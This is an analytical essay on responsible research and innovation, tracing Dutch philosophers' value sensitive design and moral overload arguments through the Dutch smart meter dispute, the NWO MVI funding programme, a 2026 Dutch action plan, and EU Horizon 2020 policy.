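# Dutch philosophers of technology and responsible research and innovation in the Netherlands, the EU and AI

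## The idea of responsible innovation and the Dutch centre that promoted it

Responsible innovation is the idea that people who develop a technology should deal with its ethical and social effects while still designing it, instead of leaving those effects to regulators and courts once the product is in use. In EU policy it is called responsible research and innovation, or RRI. The idea spread through European research policy from about 2010, and a group of Dutch philosophers of technology supplied one of the main arguments for it.

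Under responsible innovation, researchers should consider who will have to live with their results, and be ready to change a project accordingly. Firms should treat privacy or fairness as a product requirement, much like battery life. Funders should include these questions in their calls for proposals and pay for the work. These demands go beyond obeying the law, since a lawful product can still fail on moral grounds. Jeroen van den Hoven (2017), in *Ethics for the Digital Age*, gives the example of Google Glass, spectacles with a camera and an internet connection. Google tested them in 2014 and stopped the project in 2015, after strong public resistance to the possibility that wearers would secretly take pictures and collect data.

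Acting early is hard, though. At the start of a project, engineers can still change almost anything, but they know little about what the technology will do once millions of people use it. By the time they know, standards, contracts and habits have grown up around the design, and changing it is very expensive. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in 1980. Anyone who wants ethics to come early has to explain how designers could know enough at that stage to do any good.

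### The centre and its philosophers

4TU.Ethics (the 4TU.Centre for Ethics and Technology) is a joint centre of the universities of Delft, Eindhoven, Twente and Wageningen. It began in 2007 as the 3TU centre, without Wageningen. Van den Hoven, a professor at Delft, was its founding scientific director until 2013, according to the World Health Organization's biography page, *Professor Jeroen van den Hoven*; he also founded MVI, the Dutch research council's programme on responsible innovation.

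Ibo van de Poel, also at Delft, helped write the argument set out below and devised a method for turning values into design requirements. Philip Brey of Twente worked on what he called disclosive computer ethics, the search for moral choices hidden in systems that seem neutral. Vincent Blok of Wageningen was more critical. In 2015 he and Pieter Lemmens argued that people who discuss responsible innovation too readily assume that innovation is technological, commercial and good.

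The method most closely tied to the centre is value sensitive design, which came from elsewhere. The American computer scientist Batya Friedman was among the first to formulate it, in the 1990s. It starts from the claim that a design makes some actions easy and others hard, and so favours some values whether or not the designer meant it to. Designers should therefore state the values they want and treat them as requirements, alongside others such as speed or storage capacity. Van den Hoven calls the result "moral specs".

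### Moral overload and the duty to innovate

Engineers often receive conflicting requirements, such as security and privacy, and usually weigh them and settle for a compromise. *Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload* (van den Hoven, Gert-Jan Lokhorst and van de Poel, 2012) starts from the observation that a dilemma exists because of how the world happens to be, which engineers can sometimes change.

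The term "moral overload" comes from the economist Timur Kuran. Physical and practical limits determine a person's set of options, X. Each of her values sets a threshold and rules out every option that falls below it. The options that meet all the thresholds form the moral opportunity set, Xm. Moral overload occurs when Xm is empty, so every option violates at least one of her values. She may still make a justified choice, but it leaves an unmet duty and some guilt or regret, which philosophers call the moral residue.

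The next step draws on the philosopher Ruth Marcus, who proposed a second-order duty, a duty about duties. People ought to act so that they can meet all their obligations together. With O for "it ought to be that" and M for "it is possible that", the principle reads O((OA & OB) → M(A & B)). What is possible depends on the tools at hand. Suppose that nobody can do both A and B with present technology, but could with a better one. The three authors conclude that, under Marcus's principle, we ought to look for the better one. Their example is a parent who has promised to attend the neighbours' party and has no babysitter. In ancient Greece one of the two obligations would have had to give way, but a baby monitor lets the parent meet both. In the terms of the definition, the invention has enlarged X, so that Xm is no longer empty.

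The conclusion does not follow from Marcus's principle alone, because any way of removing a conflict satisfies the principle. As the 2012 paper acknowledges, one can avoid making two promises for the same evening. Money often removes a conflict too. In *What Do We Have to Lose?*, Lily Frank imagines a man named Jaap who feels obliged to join a protest in the United States but cannot afford the flight. *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic* traces some of the dilemmas of 2020 to earlier political decisions, including cuts to health budgets. The 2012 paper also concedes that hunger may have more to do with the distribution of food and land than with production, in which case better crops would treat the wrong problem. The argument therefore needs the further premise that invention is a better way out of the particular conflict than the alternatives, and that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.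 Without that premise, the principle gives a reason to innovate, but other reasons can outweigh it.

In his 2017 chapter, van den Hoven argues that if people cannot meet all their obligations at time t1, but can bring about an innovation that would let them do so at t2, then at t1 they have a duty to innovate. He adds that they may have this duty even though success is not guaranteed. But "can" assumes that the innovation is achievable, and nobody knows that at t1. His short Dutch essay in *Nederland in ideeën* describes a weaker duty, to try to innovate, which is easier to defend. This leaves open how much to spend on trying when the odds are poor and the same money could meet one of the obligations directly.

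New technology also brings new conflicts. Nuclear power lowers greenhouse gas emissions but leaves waste that lasts for thousands of years. Prenatal tests give parents a decision about abortion that earlier generations never faced. Van den Hoven, Lokhorst and van de Poel raise both cases, and answer that an innovation counts as clear moral progress when it does better on every relevant value. Few technologies would pass this test, and nobody can list every relevant value at the design stage, which is Collingridge's problem again. A weaker test, requiring only that the new conflicts be less serious than the old, would involve weighing conflicts against each other, which innovation was supposed to let us avoid. *Technology Development as a Normative Practice* similarly complains that value sensitive design and related approaches still don't give engineers a concrete rationale for ranking values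 that clash in real work.

If a value cannot be turned into a specification, the duty would still hold, because the 2012 paper counts new laws and institutions as innovation too. The design method would be weakened more, because engineers need something they can build and test, and they may end up meeting a measurable stand-in while leaving the value itself unprotected. How serious this is depends on the case. The Delft group used an electricity meter as its example most often.

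### The smart electricity meter

In January 2008 the Dutch government sent parliament the first of two bills that would put a smart meter in every home. The aims were to save energy, as a 2006 EU directive required, and to make the energy market work better. *Smart metering and privacy in Europe*, by Colette Cuijpers and Bert-Jaap Koops (2012), describes the plan. The meter would record electricity use every 15 minutes and gas use every hour. It would send the readings to the network operator, which would pass them to the energy supplier. The operator could also cut off the supply remotely. Anyone who refused the meter risked a fine of up to 17,000 euros or six months in prison.

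Readings like these show when people get up, when they are away and roughly how many live in the house. Readings taken every few minutes or seconds show much more. German researchers could use them to identify individual appliances and even the film a television was showing. Van den Hoven mentions the film example and readings every seven seconds in his account of the Dutch meter. The quarter-hourly readings in the bills were much less detailed, but they could still be useful to a burglar.

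The data protection authority objected in June 2008. The minister then required the customer's consent for sending hourly and quarter-hourly readings to suppliers, but kept daily readings compulsory, and the lower house passed the bills in July. The Dutch consumers' union, still dissatisfied, commissioned a legal study from Cuijpers and Koops, so they wrote their later account as participants. In the study, they concluded that the plan breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because the government had not shown why it needed such detailed readings or why a display inside the home would not save as much energy. On 7 April 2009 the Senate refused to accept the bills unless the minister changed them. The revised law passed in February 2011.

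A better design could have started from what van de Poel calls a values hierarchy, with a value at the top, norms that spell out what the value demands in the given setting, and requirements that an engineer can check. For the meter, part of it might look like this:

| Norm derived from privacy | Requirement | Bills as the lower house passed them |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot follow a household's daily routine | Detailed readings stay in the home, on an indoor display; the operator collects a reading every two months | The operator receives quarter-hourly electricity and hourly gas readings |
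| Finer data leave the home only with consent | The meter blocks their export until the household allows it, and the household can withdraw permission | Suppliers need consent for the finest readings and receive daily ones without it |
| The operator learns only what running the network takes | The system encrypts readings and reveals only the total for many homes | The operator receives each home's readings |

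It now looks possible to meet both obligations, to save energy and to respect privacy, as in the moral overload argument. Most of these means were available. Cuijpers and Koops had pointed to indoor displays and anonymised data in 2008, and by 2011 cryptographers had published ways to bill customers and manage the grid without seeing individual readings.

The reform instead relied on rules about what the operator may do. Under the 2011 law, a household could refuse the meter, have the operator stop reading it, accept a standard regime with readings every two months, or consent to more. But a meter that the operator has agreed not to read can technically still send readings. For this reason, the computer scientist Jaap-Henk Hoepman doubted that the law had improved privacy much. In Privacy First's *Opt-in, now that's clever!* he pointed out that operators could still take readings for "technical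 management", and argued that collection should start only after the customer opts in.

The Delft researchers nevertheless saw the episode as support for their approach. *Responsible innovation for smart metering standardisation*, a chapter from Delft, argues that the meter failed while its standard left out privacy and informed consent, and gained acceptance once the standard included them. The order of events fits this claim. *Stakeholder values and platform wars*, by Andreas Ligtvoet, Geerten van de Kaa and colleagues (2014), reports that only 2 to 3 percent refused the meter in a trial rollout to about 400,000 households in 2012 and 2013. But the threat of prison had also gone, and Cuijpers and Koops write that compulsion alarmed the Senate most. Because so much changed at once, nobody can say how much the meter's design contributed to its acceptance.

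### Judging the product or the process

For van den Hoven, innovation is responsible when it widens the set of feasible options for solving moral problems. He also requires that the people involved be able to learn the likely consequences and judge them by moral values, but his main test is whether the resulting design embodies the right values.

Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten proposed what is probably the best-known alternative in *Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation* (2013). They ask four things of those who run and fund research, rather than starting from a list of values. Anticipation means thinking through what might happen, including unwelcome possibilities. Reflexivity means that scientists and institutions examine their own assumptions and motives. Inclusion means bringing in people from outside early enough to influence the research, and responsiveness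 means being willing to change course because of what they say.

A strong point in favour of the product view is that people can check a product, whereas a firm can hold workshops and then ship the meter it had already planned. The Dutch electronic patient record is a difficult case for anyone who trusts in consultation. The project took ten years of development, lobbying and talks with stakeholders and cost an estimated 300 million euros before the Senate rejected it over privacy and security. Defenders of the process view can fairly reply that they asked for responsiveness as well as consultation, but an outsider can check whether a meter sends quarter-hourly readings far more easily than whether a ministry listened.

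But somebody has to choose the values and decide what they mean. Van den Hoven considers the objection that designers should not build their own morality into other people's tools, and that values differ too much anyway. He answers that no technology is neutral, so a designer who declines to discuss values leaves them to commerce and routine. This shows that a choice is unavoidable but not who should make it, and the process view is strongest on that question. In the first official consultation on the Dutch meter, energy companies, grid operators and telecom firms all gave their views, while the consumer's view "was not a key issue", according to the consultation's report. Nobody there represented privacy, which entered the debate when outsiders forced the issue. Van Elburg (2011) credits their opposition with moving the government from a top-down rollout to working with consumer organisations.

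A process can also stop a project, which a list of specifications seldom does. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten describe SPICE, a British project on cooling the climate with particles in the stratosphere. Its team wanted to test a hose held up by a balloon a kilometre above the ground. A review panel asked for more work on the wider implications and on talking to the public. The funders postponed the test, and in 2012 the researchers cancelled it, partly because of a patent dispute. Setting design requirements for the hose would not have led anyone to ask whether people should be preparing to cool the climate this way.

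Each view supplies something the other lacks, and van de Poel's later work draws on both. As *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* explains, he treats the introduction of a new technology as a social experiment, because some risks and benefits become known only in use. He argues that society should therefore introduce the technology in a way that lets it learn, under moral principles that include avoiding harm and respecting autonomy. This also answers Collingridge, provided the early steps are small enough to reverse. The Dutch meter was eventually introduced in roughly this way. During the two-year trial, the consumers' union warned that hackers could use the remote switch to attack the whole country's power supply, and by the end of 2013, before the large-scale rollout, the ministry had come to favour leaving the switch out.

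## The Dutch research council's programme on responsible innovation, 2008 to 2026

NWO, the Dutch research council, began funding the kind of research that the Delft philosophers had argued for through its programme on socially responsible innovation (Maatschappelijk Verantwoord Innoveren, or MVI). Van den Hoven initiated the programme within NWO in 2005, according to TU Delft's *Spreading the Responsible Innovation Approach*. *Voorbereid op de praktijk* (Sikma, Verhoef and Deuten, 2019), a study for the Rathenau Institute, the national body for technology assessment, dates the start to 2008, when NWO and five ministries launched the programme together. The earlier date is presumably that of the proposal.

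The ministries wanted research on ethical and social questions to arrive while innovators could still act on it. NWO's wording stayed close to van den Hoven's design argument. Its *HTSM MVI top-up* (2020), a late call for proposals, uses the example of a conflict between security and privacy and sets the task of finding solutions that do justice to all the relevant values. NWO also told companies that dealing with objections early would save them expensive changes later, and that ethical requirements could lead to new products instead of getting in the way.

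A council of professors coordinated MVI and guided its content. Most of them worked in ethics, the philosophy of technology, or fields such as nanotechnology and biotechnology. A group of young MVI researchers advised the council, as did a group of companies that MVI set up with the employers' federation VNO-NCW.

TU Delft calls Van den Hoven's own department "exceptionally successful" in winning MVI money. Few Dutch groups specialised in the ethics of technology, so some overlap between the people who shaped MVI and those who applied to it was probably hard to avoid, and who picked the winners matters more. In the 2016 round, an advisory board of academic and societal members assessed the applications and NWO's Humanities Board made the final decision, according to NWO (2016). The assessment rules in the 2020 call also include a code on personal interests. Under NWO's *Call for proposals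 Value from Biomass 2019* (2019), applicants could not be employees of a company in their own consortium, and a company's representative could not hold an academic job in one of the research groups applying.

### How NWO chose and ran the projects

In 2016 applicants could ask NWO for €125,000 for a small project and €250,000, €375,000 or €500,000 for a large one. The money paid for postdoctoral researchers, cover for applicants' other duties, and materials. Assessors judged proposals on their scientific quality, how well they met MVI's own criteria, and their usefulness to society.

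Each team had to combine the humanities, the social sciences, and the natural or technical sciences. NWO paid 80 percent of a project's budget, and the team had to find partners to pay the other 20 percent, with at least half of that share coming from a private party. A grant of €500,000 therefore required €125,000 from partners, including at least €62,500 in private money.

Every project also needed a valorisation panel of outside parties ("valorisation" is the Dutch policy term for putting knowledge to economic or social use). The panel discussed the research question with the team, saw interim results and helped to draw up a plan for using them. Sikma and colleagues write that the panel had to include citizens who would use the innovation or have to live with it, but under the 2019 biomass call the panel "may include" such people. The panel could only coach and advise. MVI also recommended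 that teams choose panels that fitted their ideals. A panel chosen this way is likely to be helpful, but it is less likely to tell a team that the project is a bad idea.

By 2018, the programme had 68 projects running. About 300 researchers took part, and about 160 organisations contributed, mostly research institutes and large companies. Some teams started from a social problem, as in the project *Ending poverty with potatoes*. Others studied the social effects of a technology so that its designers could adapt it, as in projects on drones and on data mining without discrimination. A few asked how to improve public acceptance of, for example, remote medical consultations or shale gas extraction.

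### The shale gas project

Shale gas is natural gas trapped in dense rock. Companies release it by pumping in water, sand and chemicals at high pressure. TU Delft cites the dispute over shale gas, along with the smart meter and the electronic patient record, as a case where people took up the ethical questions too late. If so, shale gas should have been a good subject for MVI.

The MVI project, however, was called *Maatschappelijke acceptatie van schaliegas* ("Social acceptance of shale gas"). Sikma and colleagues class it as research into how acceptance might be improved, separate from the projects meant to change a design. They mention no resulting change to a drilling plan or permit procedure. On this evidence, the project studied the public's response to a technology and did not redesign it.

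The difference matters because people can accept something for poor reasons. A company can raise acceptance of a gas well with a good campaign or a payment to the village, without changing the well. NWO's stated aim in 2020 was socially *acceptable* innovation, which is a higher standard because it depends on whether people have good reason to agree. Research on acceptance can still help to meet that standard if researchers collect people's reasons and pass them on as requirements. For example, residents' worries about their drinking water can give engineers a requirement to design for.

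But some objections cannot be turned into design requirements. A different smart meter could in principle have given both sides most of what they wanted, but a better well will not satisfy someone who thinks the country should stop extracting fossil gas. One possible answer on shale gas was not to extract it at all, and a project on how to improve acceptance is poorly suited to reaching that conclusion.

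### The rule that a company must pay

Sikma and two colleagues based their account of MVI, one of nine case studies, on its website, ministry letters, NWO's calls and annual report, and a newspaper article. They did not aim to grade the programmes, and they warn that the available material may have affected their descriptions. But the membership lists are nearly enough to support their main criticism, that society was represented on the programme council and valorisation panels mainly from an academic or business point of view. Civil society organisations sat on panels but paid less than companies and universities, or nothing, and the researchers question whether teams listened to them as closely as to paying partners.

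For *Global challenges, Dutch solutions* (2019), Van der Molen, Ludwig and colleagues held nine interviews and a workshop with experts and policymakers, and analysed 35 reports and policy documents. They credit MVI with a crucial part in building a Dutch research community on responsible innovation. But they argue that because NWO required private as well as public funding, MVI excluded every project that could not show that economic and social interests were in harmony. They link this to a wider habit in Dutch policy of treating the two as interchangeable. Some interviewees described societal challenges as "markets of tomorrow".

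This objection follows from the funding rules, so the small number of interviews hardly weakens it. It is harder to say how much good research was lost, because Van der Molen and colleagues name no project that failed for lack of a company sponsor, and researchers who know the rule may never apply. "Every project" is probably too strong, because companies have conflicting interests. The maker of a privacy-friendly meter might happily pay for research that embarrasses a competitor. Still, some useful work, such as the legal study of the smart meter, has no obvious private sponsor. To get MVI money for that study, Cuijpers and Koops would have had to find a company willing to pay for a case against the government's plan.

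There is a reasonable case for matching. NWO (2023) holds, about its later programmes, that research is most likely to bring about change when disciplines work together with public and private partners, including small firms. This seems especially true of design research. A privacy-friendly design protects nobody if no company builds it, and a company that has paid for the research has a reason to read the results. Sikma and colleagues conclude from their nine cases that programmes are more likely to keep social questions in view if the funder ties money and explicit requirements to them, for instance by having societal parties share the cost.

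All this supports having a partner with a stake in the outcome, but it does not show that the partner must be a company. Another case in the Rathenau study is Knowledge for Climate, a Dutch programme on adapting to climate change that ran until 2014. The government provided €50 million, and public authorities, companies and research institutes added €30 million. Scientists and practitioners framed the research questions together, and the results included an atlas of climate effects for local and regional governments. Public bodies could help pay for the programme because they needed the knowledge, whether or not anyone would profit from it. MVI let public bodies supply part of the matching money, but never all of it.

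Neither assessment tested whether MVI's projects led to different products. Sikma and colleagues list an evaluation of the government's industrial policy among the sources for their MVI case, but no evaluation of MVI itself.

### MVI inside industrial policy

That industrial policy, the "top sectors" approach of 2011, brought companies, researchers and government together around nine strong parts of the Dutch economy, including chemistry, energy, water and high-tech systems. MVI sought to join it after its first phase ended in 2012. TU Delft counts this as a success, because the government adopted responsible innovation as a theme for all the sectors. It also made companies from those sectors the main co-funders of MVI projects. NWO later built MVI into calls on particular technologies, on very different terms:

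| Call | Place of MVI | Money from NWO | Private contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible innovation, 2016 | Subject of the whole call | €125,000 to €500,000 per project | At least one private partner pays part |
| Value from biomass, 2019 | Compulsory part of every proposal | Up to €630,000 per project; €2.79 million in all | At least 30% of the project budget |
| High-tech systems top-up, 2020 | Optional addition to projects already funded | €100,000 to €250,000 per project; €500,000 in all | None required |

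The biomass call brought MVI to people who might never have applied to an ethics programme, since a chemist applying for it needed a co-applicant from the social sciences or humanities. But companies now had to contribute at least 30 percent of the budget, compared with a minimum of 10 percent under the rules that the Rathenau study describes, so a critical project without a commercial sponsor had even less chance of funding.

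The top-up call removed that obstacle, but it brought in MVI research only after the technical teams had chosen their questions and partners. NWO had already funded 22 high-tech projects, and their leaders could now ask for extra money to add MVI research, even if their original proposals had not mentioned it. The budget could fund at most five of the 22, or two if each received the maximum grant. The work had probably only just begun, so there was still time to influence it, but NWO itself called for social aspects to play a part from the very start.

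The energy sector also set up its own MVI programme. In a guide for applicants, Topsector Energie (2022) complained that energy innovation projects still paid too little attention to social aspects, and that proposals for social innovation sometimes counted as less innovative than proposals for a new product.

It is unclear when NWO awarded its last MVI grant. The 2020 top-up still used the MVI name. In 2026 NWO listed the steps it would take to connect social and technical research, and the list did not include a new MVI round.

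### The 2026 action plan

The new steps began in March 2024, when the AWTI, the council that advises the Dutch government on science, technology and innovation, concluded that innovation policy made too little use of the social sciences and humanities. According to the Dutch cabinet's *Kabinetsreactie AWTI-advies 'In dienst van de toekomst' en Actieplan Integrale Innovatie* (2026), the council also faulted those disciplines for paying too little attention to innovation. The AWTI argued that ignoring the social, ethical and legal side of technology delays it, as happened with the smart meter, and rejected the complaint that research in the social sciences and humanities slows it down.

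The ministers then asked NWO and three other organisations for a plan, and received it in June 2026. *Nationaal Actieplan Integrale Innovatie* (Boele, Dols and colleagues, 2026) calls for "integrated innovation", in which researchers from all disciplines work together and involve companies and civil society organisations. MVI had required much the same of its own projects.

A background study for the plan, *Verkenning naar de verankering van sociaal-maatschappelijke aspecten in onderzoeks- en innovatieprogramma's*, reported that practice was still far from this. Its researchers spoke to 11 people, mostly programme managers, collected written answers from selected projects, and discussed the results in four sessions with about 90 participants. They found that many project teams concentrate on developing the technology and bring in social scientists and humanities scholars only at the end.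 By then others have decided what the project is about, and these scholars study how to apply the technology or get people to accept it.

This finding is useful evidence because the funders had put forward their own best examples, so ordinary projects may well do worse. The study lists MVI among the programmes it covers, but none of the individual projects it lists belongs to MVI, so it cannot show whether MVI's rules brought these researchers in earlier.

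The *Verkenning* also reports that engineers and scientists in early-stage projects often see no point in an integrated approach, and can find it a burden. This makes Collingridge's dilemma worse, because the people who could still change a design easily also have the least reason to think about its users. In their social research, projects often used methods for participation, raising awareness and changing behaviour, and less often used methods concerned with ethics and responsibility.

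Boele and colleagues present two projects as good examples, though they are "integrated" in very different ways. AuthentiMark develops digital watermarks that help people tell genuine audio and video from imitations. Its social researchers study how people behave and what would keep them from adopting the watermarks, and the team plans workshops with partners such as the police, banks and libraries. STEADFAST develops swarms of small drones that gather information in a disaster. Its researchers started from the principle that AI may not make all the decisions, and they are looking for a form of autonomy that varies with the situation. STEADFAST's approach is much closer than AuthentiMark's to van den Hoven's idea of treating a value as a design requirement.

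The background study also found that compulsory co-financing sometimes shuts out relevant civil society organisations, and that partners may assume that whoever pays most has the most say. Van der Molen and colleagues had made the first of these criticisms of MVI seven years earlier, and the Rathenau study had raised the second. A plan that NWO helped to write now repeats both. Boele and colleagues recommend more flexible rules, including small, short-term contributions from organisations that cannot make multi-year commitments.

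The promised actions are more modest. NWO will make integrated innovation a theme of its 2027–2030 strategy, improve how it assesses interdisciplinary proposals, and explore whether to track how ready society is for a project's results. Its list does not mention co-financing. The agriculture ministry will work towards funding that is easier for companies and civil society organisations to use. The economics ministry is due to redesign its public-private research scheme in 2028 and will take integrated innovation into account when it does.

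The Dutch cabinet committed itself to the plan in a letter of 25 August 2026 and will review progress at least once a year. In the same letter, it set a target of 1.5 percent economic growth a year and announced a new agency for disruptive innovation. Boele and colleagues had warned that the current political emphasis on technology and growth markets could leave less attention for social questions. The top sectors policy ended in January 2026. Under the policy that replaced it, the theme that covers public support for new technology is called *maatschappelijk verdienvermogen*, roughly "societal earning power". One of its purposes is to help innovations come into use, but an innovation that comes into use can still be bad for privacy.

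## The European expert group and EU research funding, 2011 to 2026

While NWO was still running the first phase of MVI, the European Commission was considering an EU policy on responsible research and innovation. It asked an expert group chaired by van den Hoven to set out the options for a possible Communication or Recommendation, neither of which binds member states. Klaus Jacob was the rapporteur, and the other members were Linda Nielsen, Françoise Roure, Laima Rudze and Jack Stilgoe. The group had to accommodate both van den Hoven's product view and Stilgoe's process view.

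The result was the European Commission's *Options for Strengthening Responsible Research and Innovation* (2013). In it the group defined RRI as a way of working that lets the people involved do three things at an early stage:

- learn what their work may lead to and what else they could do;
- judge those outcomes and alternatives by moral values and the needs of society;
- use both the knowledge and the judgement as "functional requirements" for new research, products and services.

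In an annex, the group derived much of this from the conditions for holding a person responsible. The person must have had a choice, known what she was doing and been capable of moral judgement. But someone who deliberately makes sure that one of these conditions is not met is still responsible. A person who looks away from an accident victim, and so does not know that he is bleeding to death, ought to have known. Anyone who accepts responsibility for a project therefore also has a duty to look for alternatives, get the relevant knowledge and be able to weigh it. This duty is similar to the second-order duty in the moral overload argument.

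The requirement to build the results into the design does not follow from this analysis. A researcher who knows the consequences and judges them well might drop the project or ask for a law. The idea that she should write a specification comes from the design argument. Later in the annex, the group adds the four demands of Stilgoe's framework, including anticipation and responsiveness. The group does not explain what should happen if the people consulted reject a product that meets every requirement.

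René von Schomberg had published another definition in 2011, drawn up in consultation with his colleagues at the Commission. Arie Rip, a philosopher of science at Twente, quotes it in a 2016 essay. Von Schomberg describes a "transparent, interactive process" in which innovators and other people become responsive to each other and consider whether the innovation and its "marketable products" are ethically acceptable, sustainable and desirable. He does not ask for a specification, so a company could meet much of this definition by listening and replying, whereas van den Hoven's group would want to see what changed in the design.

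Von Schomberg is clearer than the expert group about who takes part. In the group's definition, stakeholders "that are involved" receive knowledge, but the group did not specify who they should be. In *Responsible Innovation 3*, Asveld, van Dam-Mieras and colleagues (2017) misquoted the phrase as "to be involved", which turns the definition into a demand for participation. This was probably a slip, but it shows how easily readers took RRI to be mainly about consultation.

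### The economic case

Van den Hoven's group argued that neglecting ethics wastes money. Its main evidence was a list of innovations that worked technically, were developed for good moral reasons and received large investments before running into opposition. The list included the Dutch smart meter, the Dutch patient record and the underground storage of carbon dioxide, which could help against climate change but worried people living near the sites. The group argued that markets do not prevent such failures because ethical concerns rarely show up in prices, and that academic careers do not prevent them because researchers advance through scientific excellence or commercial success.

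Some of the group's examples fit this argument poorly. The Commission had spent more than €300 million since 1982 on research into the safety of genetically modified organisms, the public's main worry, yet most Europeans still did not support genetically modified food. In 2009 EU farmers grew such crops on fewer than 100,000 hectares, compared with more than 100 million worldwide. The Commission had also adopted a code of conduct for nanotechnology in 2008, but the group conceded that codes and regulations had not yet helped to bring products to market.

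The group could answer that testing a crop for safety is different from asking early on whether people want it. That is fair, but it changes the promise, because in some cases early attention to ethics would save money by leading funders not to start a project.

The group also pointed to successes, such as European developers of privacy technology who had become world leaders in response to strict privacy rules. This is good evidence that a moral requirement can lead to new products, but it is also evidence for legislation, which the group decided not to recommend. The group admitted that the cost of failed innovation could hardly be quantified, so its economic case has no overall figure for the savings.

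### Four options, from no change to binding law

| Option | What the EU would do | Research spending within reach | Main drawback, according to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Keep existing funding rules | None beyond the present | Money still goes to waste, and national approaches drift apart |
| Dedicated funding | Apply RRI criteria to all EU research money, fund more interdisciplinary work and pay for research on RRI itself | €79 billion over seven years | Little direct effect on national and company research |
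| Voluntary coordination | Encourage national reporting, codes of conduct, training, voluntary standards and public purchasing | About €184 billion a year | Effects hard to predict; reporting is costly |
| Binding law | Make the coordination measures compulsory | €245 billion a year | Costly, inflexible and perhaps outside the EU's powers |

The expert group wanted to go beyond EU funding because the EU's research money, about €11 billion a year, was less than 5 percent of what governments, companies and universities in the EU spent on research in 2010. The group wrote that funding combined with binding law would have the largest impact, but it expected those affected to resist a law and doubted that member states would support one. It therefore preferred voluntary coordination, and added dedicated funding because the Commission could start that sooner. The group's model was research ethics,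 which had begun 20 to 25 years earlier with a few principles and gradually gained acceptance.

A law requiring "responsible innovation" would also have been hard to enforce while countries disagreed about what the term meant. But the €184 billion figure overstates what coordination could achieve, because most of the money belonged to companies, and all the organisations spending it would remain free to ignore the advice.

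### The €500 million claim

TU Delft writes that the report "formed the basis" of a Commission decision to devote about €500 million of Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020, to RRI. The sum is roughly right if it refers to the part of the programme called Science with and for Society, which received €462.2 million of the €77 billion total, or 0.6 percent, under Regulation (EU) No 1291/2013. That part also covered work outside RRI in van den Hoven's sense, such as science education. Researchers who later counted much more broadly found €1.88 billion in more than 1,100 projects that dealt with some aspect of RRI.

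The dates do not support the stronger claim that the report was the basis. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), which set out Horizon 2020, already listed RRI among the themes that should run through the whole programme. It appeared on 30 November 2011, more than a year before the report. Rip mentions a Commission workshop in May 2011 on the meaning of RRI and two reports from that year, one by von Schomberg and one by Hilary Sutcliffe. The EU had also funded research on science and society in its two previous programmes, which Archibugi, Ampollini and colleagues (2014) reviewed in *The Contribution of the European Commission to Responsible Research and Innovation*.

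Van den Hoven's group probably strengthened a case for separate science and society funding that others were already making. The 2011 proposal for Horizon 2020 had no separate amount for science and society in its main budget article, but the regulation of December 2013 did. The group's report came out between the two, and its members may have spoken to officials earlier. The regulation's recitals do not mention the report among the documents behind Horizon 2020, but such lists rarely include expert reports. The group's first choice was voluntary coordination, and the separate funding corresponds to its second choice.

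### From design requirements to a list of topics

To manage RRI across a large programme, the Commission divided it into six "keys": public engagement, gender equality, science education, open access to results, ethics and governance. It later dropped governance, reportedly because officials found it hard to apply in the work programmes. Rip thought the keys had more to do with keeping the theme alive in the bureaucracy than with the ideas behind RRI.

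It is easy to check whether a project meets the keys, and most of them are worthwhile. But a project could publish its papers openly, have a gender-balanced team and visit schools, and still develop a meter that transmits data about its owners every 15 minutes. Only the ethics key comes close to the group's demand that values become functional requirements, and an applicant can treat it as a matter of consent forms and permits.

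In November 2014, participants in a conference in Rome, held under Italy's presidency of the EU, adopted the Rome Declaration, which had no legal force. They defined RRI as a continuing process of aligning research and innovation with society's values, needs and expectations. They called on governments and funders to pay for RRI, measure how well organisations practise it and change their institutions to support it. Rip considered this the first time anyone had told organisations what they should do about RRI. TU Delft presents the declaration as confirming its approach. The declaration does reflect the group's view that marketing cannot win acceptance for a technology, but it is closer to von Schomberg's definition because it calls for people to work together and does not mention design requirements.

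Political attention soon moved away from responsible research and innovation. In 2015 the new research commissioner, Carlos Moedas, introduced his own slogan, "open innovation, open science, open to the world".

### What happened in the funded projects

NewHoRRIzon, a project coordinated by the Institute for Advanced Studies in Vienna, examined how RRI fared across Horizon 2020. In the project's first phase, the team analysed policy documents and held more than 150 interviews. It also set up 19 "social labs", in which researchers and other interested people tried out RRI in their own fields. According to the institute's *The EU promotes responsible research and innovation in principle*, projects at an early technical stage often consulted only large companies, academic experts and national policymakers. Others consulted more widely, for instance in agriculture and health, where the calls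 for proposals encouraged it.

Novitzky, Bernstein and colleagues report the fullest results in *Improve alignment of research policy and societal values* (2020). They belonged to the same project, so the two publications are not independent. They reviewed programme documents, interviewed 257 people from seven stakeholder groups, and searched the stated objectives of 13,644 projects for 10 to 12 keywords per key. They found that RRI was present in the EU's strategy documents, weaker in the calls for proposals and largely absent from the criteria for judging applications. They also cite a survey of more than 3,100 Horizon 2020-funded researchers, most of whom did not know the concept.

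Keyword counts are a crude measure because they miss a team that builds privacy into a sensor without using the listed words, but include a team that pastes in a standard paragraph. Novitzky and colleagues also point out that researchers who have never heard of RRI may still act responsibly. The finding about the criteria is firmer, because it comes from the programme's own documents. It is also the most damaging, since van den Hoven's group had suggested adding RRI to the criteria in 2013, either as a fourth criterion alongside excellence, impact and management or as part of impact. The European Research Council, which distributed about 17 percent of the Horizon 2020 budget, judged applications on scientific excellence alone, so a better plan for RRI did not improve an applicant's chances.

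RRI is harder to promote in companies, because they fund most European research and need not follow EU funding rules when they spend their own money. The Delft group worked on this problem in PRISMA, a Horizon 2020 project designed around eight pilots with companies. Such pilots can show how a willing firm might put RRI into practice, but they reveal little about reluctant firms.

In *Responsible Innovation 3*, Vincent Blok and colleagues found that companies developing healthier food did not seem to make ethical decisions throughout the innovation process. Senior managers might instead make them when setting strategy. In the same volume, Merel Noorman and colleagues found that companies made decisions too quickly and provisionally for the broad deliberation that RRI calls for. If both are right, a method aimed at design teams may reach people who have little say over the product's purpose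 and no time to consult widely.

### An unclear idea with a commercial purpose

Novitzky and colleagues blame how the Commission implemented RRI more than the idea itself. This conclusion is unsurprising, because they worked on a project meant to promote RRI. Their evidence would also fit the explanation that RRI was too vague to implement.

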